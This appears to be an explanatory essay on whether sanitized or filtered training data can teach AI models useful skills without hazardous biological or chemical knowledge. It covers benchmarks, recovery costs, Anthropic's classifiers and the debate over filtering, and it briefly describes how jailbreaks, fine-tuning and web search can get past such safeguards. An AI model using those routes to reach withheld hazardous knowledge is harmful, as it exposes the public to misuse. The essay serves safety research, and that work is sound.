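# Can sanitized proxy data teach a needed skill without the hazardous knowledge?

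## What sanitized proxy data is and how its success is measured

Sanitized proxy data is training data that stands in for hazardous material. Developers use it when an AI model needs a useful skill but should not absorb the dangerous content that usually comes with it. Examples include rendered pictures in place of confidential photographs, or a scientific corpus with the most hazardous documents removed. Developers need such substitutes because some knowledge is dual-use, meaning it serves both legitimate work and serious harm.

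Nuclear inspection is a simple example. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. Its inspectors could save time with software that spots containers of uranium hexafluoride in photographs. The containers are large cylinders used throughout the commercial fuel cycle. But the agency keeps its inspection data confidential, so most researchers cannot train on it. In *Data Validation Experiments with a Computer-Generated Imagery Dataset for International Nuclear Safeguards*, Gastelum, Shead and Marshall of Sandia National Laboratories in the United States built 3D models of the cylinders from published industry standards, placed them in photographed or computer-built scenes, and rendered one million images. They took image models that already handled ordinary pictures, trained them further on the renders alone, and tested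 them on real photographs from open sources. The models did noticeably worse on the photographs than on new renders, a loss researchers call the reality gap.

This case is easy in one respect, because the cylinder itself is not secret. Gastelum and colleagues chose it partly because it was unclassified. The IAEA guards its records of real sites, and a rendered image of a cylinder in an imaginary oil refinery contains none of that information. In biology or chemistry, the same paragraph may contain both what a model should learn and what it should not.

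### Pretraining, fine-tuning and open weights

Most of the research concerns language models, which developers train in stages. In pretraining, the model starts from random weights (the adjustable numbers inside it) and learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a very large body of text. Fine-tuning is further training of the pretrained model on a smaller set of data. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining and that this knowledge is hard to remove later. That is the main reason to change the data before training.

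The question matters most for open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights so that anyone can run the model and train it further. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), advanced open-weight models trail the best proprietary ones by only several months. A company that runs a model on its own computers can screen requests or withdraw a bad version, but nobody can recall a downloaded copy, and its owner can switch off any external screen. Casper and colleagues accept that fine-tuning on enough data will undo any safeguard, so the realistic aim is to make undoing it require a lot of training and data.

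### The kinds of substitute

Five kinds of substitute recur in the research, and they differ a good deal in how much of the original they keep.

- Renders and simulations replace recordings of the real thing. They have a side benefit: the software that draws the scene also writes the labels, so the labels are exact.
- Redaction blanks out words or passages and keeps the rest of the document. Developers use it routinely for personal data, as the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes for one recent language model. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, applied it to a whole subject. A classifier marked the medical tokens in a web corpus, a placeholder took their place, and the model got no training signal for predicting them.
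- Rewriting replaces a hazardous document with a version, usually written by a model, that keeps the harmless information. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried a harsher variant in which a language model rewrote biology papers to make them false.
- Abstract data, also called procedural data, has structure but no facts about the world. Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Pretraining*, generated sequences of balanced brackets, lists to sort or reverse, and the successive states of a simple cellular automaton (a row of cells that update by a fixed rule). A short algorithm produces all of it. Text written by another language model is different, because it can carry over whatever facts that model knows.
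- A filtered corpus is the original collection minus the documents that a filter flags. Removing them also thins out the legitimate science nearby, so developers may top the corpus up. In one of their models O'Brien and colleagues filled the gaps in the last stage of training with documents that contained suspicious keywords but that a second, more careful classifier had cleared.

### Structure and facts

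All of these rest on the idea that a dataset's structure can be separated from the particular facts it contains. Structure means the regularities and procedures that transfer to new material, such as how to match an opening bracket with its partner or how to find the sentence in a passage that answers a question. An example of a particular fact is which mutation a named virus acquired in a given experiment.

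Ordinary pretraining teaches skills and knowledge together, and Jiang and colleagues regard the way the two become entangled as a weakness of current models. To check that their abstract data helps because of its structure, they shuffled the sequences, which kept the same symbols in the same proportions but destroyed their order. The benefit on later tasks disappeared. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models lacked biology facts but kept the skill of reading. The models did badly on biology questions from memory but well when the prompt included a passage with the answer.

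Structure is harder to separate from hazardous knowledge when the skill is practical know-how. A method for troubleshooting a laboratory culture counts as structure because it is a procedure, but it may carry over from harmless organisms to harmful ones.

### A test with two halves

Sanitized proxy data succeeds if a model trained on it learns the useful skill but not the hazardous knowledge. Each condition is trivial to meet alone, since a model that learned nothing has no hazardous knowledge, and training a model on all the data, including the hazardous material, gives it every useful skill the data could teach.

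Researchers test a model on the subject it is meant not to learn (the withheld domain, which papers call the forget set) and on the subjects in which it should remain capable (the kept domain, or retain set). They compare the results with those of a twin that differs only in having been trained on the full data. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) trained such pairs from scratch at the AI company Anthropic. They drew the filtered corpus from a larger pool so that both twins saw the same number of examples.

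The retained subjects closest to the withheld one deserve the most attention, because an over-broad filter harms performance there. The average score across all subjects can stay high even when performance in a neighbouring field drops.

### The relative score

For multiple-choice tests, Chen and colleagues summarise the comparison in one number:

$$\text{relative score} = \frac{\text{accuracy after filtering} - \text{chance}}{\text{accuracy without filtering} - \text{chance}}$$

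The score subtracts chance accuracy because a model that guesses among four options is right 25% of the time. In an invented example, an unfiltered model answers 60% of hazard questions correctly and its filtered counterpart answers 32%. The score is (32 − 25) / (60 − 25) = 7/35 = 0.20, so a fifth of the above-chance performance remains. A good substitute gives a score well below 1 on the hazard and close to 1 on useful skills.

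Chen and colleagues published less dramatic figures. Accuracy on hazard questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, which gives a relative score of 0.67, or what they call a 33% relative reduction. That description is fair, but the ratio is less reliable when the starting model is weak, because the denominator is small. Here the unfiltered model scored only 8.7 points above guessing, and each accuracy has a margin of 0.4 points.

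Chance may also be the wrong floor. On the biology part of WMDP, the question set that most of these studies use, O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46%. In the invented example, a model with no knowledge of biology could use that method to get (46 − 25) / 35 = 0.60, as if most of the knowledge had survived. They therefore dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. In a second version, they scored each answer separately so that the model could not compare the options.

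### Loss and recovery cost

Small models often score near chance on exams whatever their training, so researchers also use loss, which measures how badly a model predicts a text. Loss is the average, over all tokens, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, and its unit is the nat. If the model always gives the right token a probability of one half, its loss is 0.69, and at one quarter it is 1.39. A substitute that works leaves the loss high on text from the withheld domain and unchanged on other text. Some papers report perplexity, the exponential of the loss, which would be 2 and 4 in the two examples above. Chen and colleagues convert perplexity to the same scale as their relative score by taking 2 minus the ratio of filtered to unfiltered perplexity, so a 10% rise in perplexity gives 0.90.

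Recovery cost measures how much further training it would take to bring a filtered or unlearned model up to the level of a model trained on everything. An unlearned model is one that has been through a procedure to erase knowledge it already had. Recovery cost shows how hard it would be for someone to restore the missing knowledge, which accuracy and loss do not. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) count a model as recovered when it matches its unfiltered counterpart on the same metric, and they calculate the price of the computing. Their most expensive case came to about 80 US dollars.

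The amount of fine-tuning a model needs to recover withheld knowledge is easy to misread, because papers measure it in different units and often report only a ratio. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) withheld medical text and added active suppression of medicine to ordinary filtering. At one billion parameters (weights), their model needed 20 times as much fine-tuning text to recover as a model with filtering alone. It needed 2.09 million tokens rather than 0.10 million, but 2.09 million is only about 0.01% of the model's pretraining data. Whether a model appears to have recovered also depends on the metric. At the end of the same fine-tuning run, well after the suppressed model had caught up with the unfiltered one on medical text, it still had a higher loss on medical exam questions than the model with filtering alone.

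The amount of training needed to restore removed knowledge also differs from the "compute slowdown" that Rathi and Radford report. An unfiltered model could have matched their largest redacted model at medicine with about one seven-thousandth of the pretraining compute. This ratio measures how little medicine the redacted model knows. Teaching it medicine would not necessarily take 7,000 times the effort, because it already handles language and related science. When Glarou and Jaggi fine-tuned a smaller model trained by the same method, it caught up after about 230,000 tokens.

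Whoever does the fine-tuning needs suitable data as well as computing power. O'Brien and colleagues think data may be the real bottleneck, and point out that WMDP and its accompanying text collections cost over $200,000 to make. Most published recovery costs are calculated on the assumption that the data is already available, so they probably reflect the cost to a well-supplied adversary better than the cost to a novice.

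### What WMDP and MMLU measure

For *The WMDP Benchmark* (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) had academics and technical consultants write four-option questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. The final set has 3,668 questions. *ICCU* (2026), a paper on unlearning, lists 1,273 in biology, 1,987 in cybersecurity and 408 in chemistry. The questions were meant not to be dangerous in themselves, so the writers targeted precursors, neighbours and components of hazardous knowledge, and removed anything that experts flagged as sensitive.

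A low score on the test is therefore more informative than a high one. Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with serious misuse, while a model with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows into a working plan.

Researchers usually measure useful ability with MMLU, the exam introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020). It has roughly 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. People without specialist training scored 34.5%, and the paper's estimate for experts is about 89.8%.

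MMLU covers so many subjects that its overall score can hide damage to a few of them. In the first version of their paper, Li and colleagues applied an unlearning method to a model with seven billion parameters. Accuracy fell from 65.5% to 29.3% on WMDP biology but only from 58.5% to 57.0% on MMLU, giving relative scores of 0.11 and 0.96. Both look close to ideal, but accuracy on MMLU's virology questions dropped sharply, and medical students need much of that material. To detect such damage, O'Brien and colleagues report high-school and college biology separately from the 53 subjects that have little to do with biology.

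### Two senses of "proxy"

The word "proxy" has two meanings in this literature. In "proxy data" it means a substitute used for training, like the rendered cylinders. In the name WMDP, and in O'Brien and colleagues' phrase "biothreat proxy knowledge", it means a stand-in used to measure danger. A study can use either kind of proxy without the other. Most public studies train on a filtered corpus with no artificial substitute in it and measure the outcome on a stand-in.

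Researchers have decent reasons to use a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Publishing a test of the real thing would give some of that knowledge to attackers. A stand-in also lets researchers share their work. EleutherAI, the non-profit laboratory behind the *Deep Ignorance* study, explains in a post of the same name that it could be relatively open about data and results because the filtered knowledge was not unsafe in itself. Rathi and Radford give another reason, which is that they lacked the resources to train models large enough to show actual dangerous capabilities. They withheld medicine instead and tried to preserve biology. Medicine suits this purpose because it is rich in facts, small models can learn a measurable amount of it, and biology is an obvious close neighbour.

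Li and colleagues made one direct check of whether results on stand-ins carry over to hazardous knowledge. They tested two models on 122 biosecurity questions they had withheld as too sensitive to publish. Both before and after unlearning, the models scored about the same on these as on the public biology questions. This is the right kind of evidence, but it covers two models, one unlearning method and only multiple-choice recall. We can infer little from it about whether a model could guide someone through practical work.

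Medicine is a more distant stand-in, and its breadth is a particular concern. Glarou and Jaggi removed a fifth of their corpus to withhold it, but developers would presumably most like to withhold a much narrower slice of science. Casper and colleagues interpret the existing studies as showing that filtering gives durable protection when it removes an entire scientific domain, but not when it targets a niche topic. If they are right, experiments on medicine will tend to overstate how well the same filtering would work on a narrow hazard.

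## Three views on whether a skill can be separated from hazardous knowledge

Casper and colleagues' distinction between removing a whole domain and removing a niche topic is part of a wider disagreement. Some researchers think hazardous knowledge is a small, specific part of a field that developers can leave out while keeping the rest. Others think it is so entangled with ordinary science that removing enough of it to matter would also remove much of the science. A third view is that developers should train on the real material and control who can use what the model learned from it. People move between these positions. Kyle O'Brien, the first author of *Deep Ignorance*, has argued for filtering and proposed a form of access control, and in late 2026 he wrote that filtering alone does not make open-weight models safe.

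### The case for leaving the hazard out

Developers usually make a language model safer after pretraining, by training it to refuse dangerous requests or by screening its inputs and outputs. Rathi and Radford object that these measures leave the capability in the underlying model. An attacker can still reach it by fine-tuning or with a jailbreak, which is a prompt that gets a model to ignore its restrictions. Developers then end up patching one jailbreak after another. A model that never learned the material cannot reveal it. Stephen Casper of the UK AI Security Institute, a co-author of *Deep Ignorance*, said in the University of Oxford's *Study finds filtered data stops openly-available AI models from performing dangerous tasks* that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities", even after further training attempts. Casper and colleagues' later paper on open-weight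 models is more cautious.

The argument assumes that the hazardous knowledge is a small and specific part of what the model would otherwise learn. O'Brien thinks the published results support this for biology, and that a model can lose dangerous capabilities while keeping a college-level understanding of the subject. This is plausible on its face, since universities teach biology to many students without teaching them to make weapons.

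O'Brien also argues that the result depends on what replaces the removed documents. Suppose a corpus has 1,000 biology documents and a filter removes 300. If the developer replaces them with random web pages, the model sees 30% less biology and will probably do worse on an ordinary biology exam, even if the removed documents contained nothing the exam covers. If the developer replaces them with general biology, the total amount of biology stays the same. O'Brien reports that this prevented most of the loss of harmless knowledge in his team's experiments. So when a filtered model gets worse at a neighbouring subject, the cause may be entanglement, or the model may just have had less practice in that subject.

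Replacement matters because filters remove so much data. According to the University of Oxford, the filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed around 8–9% of the dataset. Documents that would really help someone make a biological weapon are surely a far smaller share of any general corpus, so most of what the filter removed was probably harmless.

Researchers who work with abstract data hope to go further and teach reasoning separately from facts. If a model can learn to reason from bracket sequences and sorting exercises, developers could then choose which facts to teach it. Jiang and colleagues see this as a possible way to disentangle reasoning from knowledge. Filtering would also do less damage, because deleting a document would make the model lose some facts but not much skill.

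Two further points favour separability. Rathi and Radford found that filtering individual tokens became more effective as their models grew, whereas a believer in entanglement might expect larger models to fill the gaps more easily. At least one large developer has also thought filtering worth doing. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) reported that OpenAI screened the pretraining data of its open-weight model for hazardous biosecurity knowledge, reusing filters it had built for GPT-4o. OpenAI's use of filters is weak evidence that they work well, and a researcher interviewed for the same article complained that the big companies reveal very little about how they pretrain their models.

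### Why Anthropic judged filtering a poor fit

Jerry Wei, who works on safeguards against misuse at Anthropic, argued the opposing case on X in early 2026. The company had looked into filtering as a defence against chemical and biological weapons and decided against it. Wei grants that the idea is attractive because developers would not have to worry about jailbreaks or stolen weights if models knew nothing about dangerous topics, and few other safeguards offer that. He gives three reasons for the decision.

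When Anthropic removed only information directly about chemical and biological weapons, its models' abilities in those areas changed relatively little. This is probably because the dangerous tasks draw mostly on ordinary chemistry and biology, which such a narrow filter leaves in place.

Broader filtering had mixed results. Wei concedes that more research might have improved them, but thinks success would probably have meant removing a very broad range of biology and chemistry. That would make the models much less useful to scientists, and Anthropic was not sure the reduction in risk was worth the loss. This tradeoff is a matter of judgement, and someone could accept all of Wei's technical findings and still weigh it differently.

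The remaining reason is that agents, which are models that use tools and carry out long tasks by themselves, can search for what they do not know. Wei says Anthropic tried to filter for this as well but did not get enough assurance against misuse. He expects the problem to grow as models do more of their own research.

The point about agents does not depend on entanglement. One participant in the online discussion of Wei's statement showed this by imagining a perfect filter, which removes all the dangerous knowledge, leaves the model's other abilities intact, works at any model size and withstands every attempt to draw the knowledge out. The model could still find the dangerous material on the web and reason about it. The developer would have to train the model not to do this or monitor it while it works, and a developer who could do either reliably would not need the filter.

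This is a good argument if the other safeguards are reliable. If they sometimes fail, a model that lacks the background knowledge may be less useful to whoever gets past them. The argument also applies only when the developer is running the model, which excludes downloaded copies of open-weight models.

Wei's account seems very different from the research Anthropic published in August 2025, in which Chen and colleagues concluded that they could effectively separate harmful from harmless data. The two may conflict less than they appear to.

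Wei might well call the three-point drop that Chen and colleagues measured on hazard questions a relatively small effect. He gave no figures, so nobody outside the company can tell whether he meant the same experiments. Chen and colleagues were also cautious about dual-use material and left open how far a targeted change to the data can affect only the harmful part.

Wei limits his conclusion to chemical and biological weapons. He would not rule out filtering out material on subjects with little dual-use content, or papers on AI control, which is research on how to keep an untrustworthy model from doing damage. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 describes a problem with similar material. About 150,000 transcripts from the company's own research on deceptive models ended up in the pretraining data, and an early version of the model sometimes treated their fictional details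 as real. Anthropic now adds machine-readable markers to the transcripts it publishes so that developers can exclude them from training, and a model presumably loses very little without them.

### Was Claude Opus 4 a failed test of filtering?

Another participant in the discussion wrote that Anthropic had already filtered some chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) material out of Claude Opus 4's training data, hoping to keep the model below a danger threshold, but that the model did not end up clearly below it. If true, this would be important evidence, because most public experiments use much smaller models.

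Anthropic's documents support only the second half of the remark. In its account of the training data, Anthropic mentions "several data cleaning and filtering methods", including deduplication and classification, but does not say what the classifiers were meant to detect. Nor does it mention filtered training data in its account of the CBRN tests. The six-part safeguards plan in Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) includes classifiers, monitoring and rewards for people who report jailbreaks, but not pretraining filters.

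The test results are inconclusive. Opus 4 beat human experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, while an earlier Claude model beat them on 18. A filter might cause such a drop, but a difference of one question is far too small to show that it did, and Anthropic considers the test unreliable because people graded it by hand.

The threshold is easier to check. Anthropic requires its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections for models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds obtain and use CBRN weapons. In one trial, participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only basic internet resources scored 25% on average, and those who also had Opus 4 without its safeguards scored 63%, or 2.53 times as much. Anthropic had decided beforehand that a ratio of up to 2.8 would keep risk acceptable and that 5 or more would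 add significant risk. It judged 2.53 too close to 2.8 to rule out the need for ASL-3 protections, so it released the model with them as a precaution.

The trial also helps explain why Wei and O'Brien reach different conclusions. Anthropic measured how much better people did with a model that could search the web, while *Deep Ignorance* mainly tested what a model could recall in an exam. A filter could greatly reduce what a model recalls but do much less to reduce the help it gives people when it can search the web.

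### Could a good reasoner work out what is missing?

Several people in these discussions argue more generally against separability. Humans developed every existing dangerous technology without instructions, so a sufficiently capable model that understands the underlying science well could do the same, however carefully the developer had removed the instructions. A user might only need to describe what the technology should do, without naming it.

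The second step of the argument is meant to show that better filters cannot help. A model would reconstruct the missing knowledge using the same abilities that make it useful for ordinary science, so a developer could prevent this only by removing most of physics, chemistry or biology, or by making the model worse at reasoning. One participant suggested that, in the limit, a model that learned the harmless material well enough would have to learn everything else too. Another replied that "well enough" does not correspond to anything real. That objection is fair, because actual models learn their subjects imperfectly, and we can infer little from the limiting case about how much a given model could reconstruct.

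In 2025 people could also answer that language models were poor at original work. That answer is much weaker at the end of 2026.

A better answer is that people did not obtain most of this knowledge by reasoning alone. They ran experiments, and many of the results could have come out otherwise. A strong reasoner may be able to rederive a theorem or find a flaw in a piece of software it can inspect. It cannot deduce in the same way which mutation changed the behaviour of a particular virus, although it might narrow the possibilities and so save someone a lot of laboratory work. I would therefore expect

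 the argument to have more force in cybersecurity than in virology.

### O'Brien's reply to Wei

O'Brien welcomed Wei's statement but thought the field needed more evidence before changing its mind in either direction. His reply is mostly a list of things Wei had left out:

- How did the loss of dangerous capability compare with the loss of neighbouring dual-use knowledge, both measured against an unfiltered model?
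- Was the filter a simple list of banned words, or a pipeline with several stages?
- If neighbouring knowledge suffered, did Anthropic try to restore it by fine-tuning on additional safe data?
- Did it replace the filtered documents with harmless ones from nearby subjects?
- Were the tests like textbook exams, or did experts design tasks for agents?
- Did Anthropic run these particular experiments, or extrapolate from simpler ones?

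The questions about repair and replacement matter most for entanglement. If Anthropic deleted documents without replacing them with related material, its broad filters would have appeared to harm useful skills more than necessary. The answer to the question about agents could weaken O'Brien's position, because his evidence comes largely from exams.

He expects crude filters to struggle to separate a skill precisely from hazardous knowledge, and says too little is publicly known to tell how precise a good filter could be. He most wanted a study of how the effects of filtering change with model size, but his collaborators had lacked the computing power to run one. Wei's statement is a useful report from a company with large models and good tests, but it is hard to evaluate without the numbers.

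O'Brien also questions whether most users need the disputed knowledge. Only a fairly small group of scientists may benefit from it, while the risk of misuse comes from the general public. He proposes that a developer pretrain a model on filtered data and offer that version to over 99% of users. The developer would then train a copy on the removed material and offer it to people who had registered in advance, such as biologists. The plan works because a filtered model can learn the missing subject later, which also makes filtering vulnerable to attackers.

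### Keeping the knowledge and controlling access

O'Brien's second copy is already a form of access control. Other supporters of access control would have the model learn the hazardous material from the start. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes research with AE Studio on confining each dual-use subject to a removable part of the model. The company calls filtering "a blunt instrument" because it produces one model with one fixed set of abilities. A vetted biosecurity laboratory may need advanced virology that the public version should lack, and the company says that providing both would take two separate training runs, which would be prohibitively expensive for the largest models. O'Brien's plan to split a model late in training would avoid much of that cost.

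The more basic argument is that defenders need dual-use knowledge. Understanding software can help someone repair a vulnerability or exploit it, and virology helps people make vaccines as well as dangerous pathogens. Leaving this knowledge out of a model protects the public from misuse, but defenders lose it too. Access control is meant to keep the knowledge in the model and let developers decide case by case who can use which parts.

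Anthropic has used a version of this approach since it released Opus 4, leaving the knowledge in the model and placing controls around the model. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) describes how separate language models read the inputs and outputs in real time and block a narrow range of harmful information, at first only about biological weapons. Organisations with a legitimate need can apply for exemptions. Anthropic checks that they are genuine, have adequate security and have followed its rules in the past, and it continues to monitor them afterwards.

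Wei prefers these classifiers to filtering partly because they are easy to change. When someone finds a new jailbreak, Anthropic can often adjust the classifiers within one to ten days, whereas changing a pretraining filter requires retraining the model. The classifiers are also hard to get past. In a public challenge with an earlier version, 339 people got past them on the first of eight questions, but only four managed all eight, after an average of about 50 hours. Anthropic warns that the version it deployed uses smaller classifiers, so it may be less robust than the one tested.

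However, a control around the model has to be switched on everywhere. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's classifiers did not run on any traffic through its human-feedback platforms from May 2025 until April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. This does not show that anyone misused the model, but it does show that a gap in operations can expose any hazardous knowledge the model has, which would not happen if the model had never learned it.

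### O'Brien's reassessment

Filtering looked especially promising for open-weight models because access controls don't work once anyone can download the weights. In autumn 2026 O'Brien wrote that he had come to worry about this promise. He argues that filtering alone is insufficient because attackers can fine-tune the model on the missing material or put that material in the prompt, and he fears that companies are treating filtering as a robust solution. He thinks aggressive filtering may work for a time but will not hold up as models improve.

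O'Brien now thinks his own paper, *Deep Ignorance*, was too optimistic and should have put more weight on the ways filtering fails, though it did report these limitations. He also regrets a footnote arguing that a model with a search tool would give an attacker little extra help, because the attacker could use the search tool directly. That seemed reasonable when people mostly used models as chatbots. But by autumn 2026, O'Brien was getting enormous help from agents that ran his experiments around the clock, even though he could code himself. Someone who can find the relevant papers might gain just as much from an agent that reads and applies them.

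O'Brien still claims that filtering prevents learning, but he has changed his view of how much protection this gives once someone else has the weights. He says a robust solution would stop an open-weight model from learning the target knowledge later or reasoning about it when a user supplies it. He thinks this will take new science because scaling up known techniques will not be enough, and he urges developers to invest in it immediately. The problem is difficult because the skill to be blocked, reading a technical document and reasoning about it, is also one of the most useful things a model can do.

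### Where the views part

Four points divide these positions, and experiments can address each of them.

One question is whether a skill transfers when a model learns the structure of a task without the facts. Abstract data and renders used in place of photographs both depend on this. Successful transfer would not show that the skill is separable from hazardous knowledge, though, because the skill may carry over to hazardous subjects too.

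Wei and O'Brien disagree most directly about how much removing documents harms related knowledge. A fair test would replace the removed documents with related harmless ones and include both narrow and broad filters, because a narrow filter may do little harm to related knowledge but also achieve little.

It is also unclear whether a model that lacks hazardous knowledge will continue to lack it. The model can regain the knowledge if someone fine-tunes it, if a user supplies the material, or if it searches the web or infers the answer from what it already knows. These routes call for different defences. A filter that makes the knowledge harder to restore by fine-tuning doesn't stop the model from finding it on the web, and a model without web access may still be able to infer it.

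Finally, a useful skill may require the hazardous knowledge itself. Someone designing a vaccine may have to understand the dangerous virus, and a classifier that blocks hazardous requests has to recognise them. In such cases, even perfect proxy data would leave out something legitimate users need, and the developer must either give up the skill or control access to the real material.

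## Can data without facts teach a skill?

Abstract data, such as a string of brackets, is the purest substitute because it contains nothing hazardous to learn. If a model can learn a useful skill from it, at least part of that skill doesn't depend on facts about the world. Researchers usually test this with a warm-up, in which they briefly train a new model on abstract sequences before its ordinary training. They then compare it with a model that began ordinary training from random weights.

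### How the sequences are generated

Jiang and colleagues generate balanced brackets with a short program. They use four, eight or sixteen kinds of bracket, which gives a vocabulary of 8, 16 or 32 symbols. At each step the program opens a new bracket with probability 0.49 and otherwise closes one. When the number of symbols left equals the number of open brackets, it can only close brackets, so every sequence is balanced and exactly 128 symbols long. A short example is ([{}]). In a looser variant the pairs may cross, as in ([{])}. To predict a closing bracket, a model has to find an opening one that may be many symbols back.

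Their stack sequences work differently. A stack is a memory in which the last item to go in is the first to come out, like a pile of plates. Each ordinary symbol in the input goes on top of the pile, and the symbol P removes whatever is on top. After a separator, the model must list what remains, from top to bottom. A queue is the same except that P removes the oldest item. For the invented input 4 7 P 9 2 P, the two memories change like this:

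| Input symbol | Stack (top first) | Queue (oldest first) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 7 | 7 4 | 4 7 |
| P | 4 | 7 |
| 9 | 9 4 | 7 9 |
| 2 | 2 9 4 | 7 9 2 |
| P | 9 4 | 9 2 |

The correct answer is 9 4 for the stack and 9 2 for the queue. The numbers are arbitrary labels, so the model can only get the answer right by tracking what each P removed. Training counts only errors in the answer, because no model could predict the random input.

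### What brackets do for a language model

*Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data* (Guo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea that data without facts can teach a skill to Papadimitriou and Jurafsky, who showed in 2020 that training on music or computer code could give a model structure that helped with natural language. *Between Circuits and Chomsky* (Hu, Petty and colleagues, 2025) used formal languages, such as crossing brackets, and argued that they give a model a bias towards the nested structure of grammar.

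Jiang and colleagues asked more broadly which skills each kind of sequence improves, beginning with tiny two-layer models. In a retrieval test, the model sees 30 pairs of a marker and a value, then one of the markers again, and must give the matching value. All the models trained on this task for the same number of steps. Those that started from random weights got about 10% right, while those that had first trained on four kinds of bracket got 98%. Such gains depended on the order of the symbols, as the shuffling test had shown.

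The same bracket warm-up lowered the models' accuracy at adding numbers written backwards from 76% to 36%, although the scores without a warm-up varied a lot between runs. Warming up on a cellular automaton instead raised backwards addition to 91% but left retrieval at about 10%. Each kind of abstract data seems to train a particular operation, which helps with later tasks that need it and can interfere with those that don't.

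Jiang and colleagues then moved to larger models and ordinary training data. Training first on abstract sequences equal to 0.1–0.3% of the later data was enough to improve on standard training. With this warm-up, models with around 124 million parameters reached the same loss using only 55% of the usual language data, 67% of the code or 86% of the mathematics. The warm-up still helped at 1.3 billion parameters and with more data, but the savings were smaller, as the model needed 66% of the language data and 75% of the code.

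Skills and facts may not occupy separate parts of a model, so a developer can't safely assume they could build the skill in one part and add the facts in another. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, have attention layers, which move information between positions in a text, and MLP layers, which researchers believe store much of the factual knowledge. In the retrieval test, keeping only the attention layers from a model that had practised copying raised accuracy from 19% to 99%. But for natural language, keeping only the MLP layers worked best, and cut the text needed from 55% to 42%. Nobody has explained how data without facts improves the layers thought to hold them.

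### Following a chain of facts

Retrieving one value involves little reasoning. In *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity*, Shinnick, Saratchandran and colleagues (2026) tested models on multi-hop questions, which are closer to reasoning because they require several facts in sequence. For example, to say where a film's director was born, a model must first identify the director.

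The researchers trained models of 135 and 360 million parameters first on stack sequences, which made up about 1% of the pretraining tokens, then on educational web text, and finally on about 20,000 questions from each of three question sets. They scored the answers by F1, which combines the share of the model's words that appear in the correct answer with the share of the correct answer's words that the model included. On MuSiQue, whose questions take two to four steps, the smaller model's score rose from 38.1 to 42.0. The gains on the other two sets were 2.2 and 0.9 points.

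Despite these improvements, the warm-up left the loss on ordinary text about the same, and made it slightly worse in the larger model. The models improved on questions where each step depends on the one before, but not consistently on questions that compare or combine separate facts. That pattern is better evidence of a transferred skill than a general rise in scores would be.

Replacing the stack with a queue made the models do worse on the questions than models with no warm-up, even though a queue also requires a model to keep track of a changing memory. It's hard to see why anyone would have predicted the difference between the two, so a developer who wanted abstract data for a particular skill would apparently have to find it by trial and error.

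Stack training helped most when it came first, less when Shinnick and colleagues inserted it partway through the language data, and not at all after language pretraining, even at the best learning rate they tried. The advantage from starting with it lasted through 2.69 billion tokens of language. Developers therefore have to include the warm-up in the original training run, since adding it to a finished model would probably achieve nothing.

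### Symbols before pictures

If a bracket warm-up teaches something general, it should also help models that never process text. *Can You Learn to See Without Images?* (Shinnick, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on vision transformers, which normally cut a picture into patches and convert each patch into a list of numbers. The researchers skipped that step and fed in bracket symbols, each represented by its own fixed random list of numbers. They hid half of the closing brackets and trained the model to fill them in. Then they discarded the parts specific to brackets and trained the model on photographs as usual.

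The warm-up took 1% of the training budget. On ImageNet-1K, a standard test of recognising what is in a photograph, it raised accuracy from 77.5% to 79.2%. The model could instead match the accuracy of ordinary training with 28% fewer image examples. On a smaller image set, ordered brackets raised accuracy from 68.5% to 72.0%, while shuffled brackets lowered it to 67.2%. Strings that only repeated themselves didn't help either, which suggests that nesting was the useful property.

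Earlier vision research had used abstract pictures, often to avoid the privacy and fairness problems of real photographs, a motive close to the one behind sanitized proxy data. FractalDB, a collection of computer-generated fractals, was originally meant to replace natural images in pretraining altogether. Jiang and colleagues also describe 2024 work by Nakamura and others, who pretrained on variations of a single fractal image and, after fine-tuning, matched models pretrained on ImageNet. In the bracket study, a short fractal warm-up did worse than a bracket warm-up of equal size on ImageNet-1K and lowered accuracy on the smaller datasets. This comparison is a little unfair, because the fractals were designed for much longer training.

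Training on fractals or brackets can evidently prepare a model to learn from photographs. The model still needs photographs or realistic renders of objects to learn what they look like.

### Do the gains survive a stronger comparison?

Most of these experiments used small models, and *Logic Before Language* (Cheng, Aletras and Valentino, 2026) criticized earlier work for the same reason. Two studies from autumn 2026 put the idea to harder tests and reached rather different conclusions.

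In *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) gave every model the same total amount of computing, so a model that used some of it on brackets or cellular automata had less left for text. The abstract data never produced a lower loss than ordinary text, even when only 100 million tokens of text were allowed and the alternative was repeating the same text. At the largest scale, 881 million parameters and 50 billion tokens, a warm-up on abstract data did not improve loss or results on a broad set of benchmarks.

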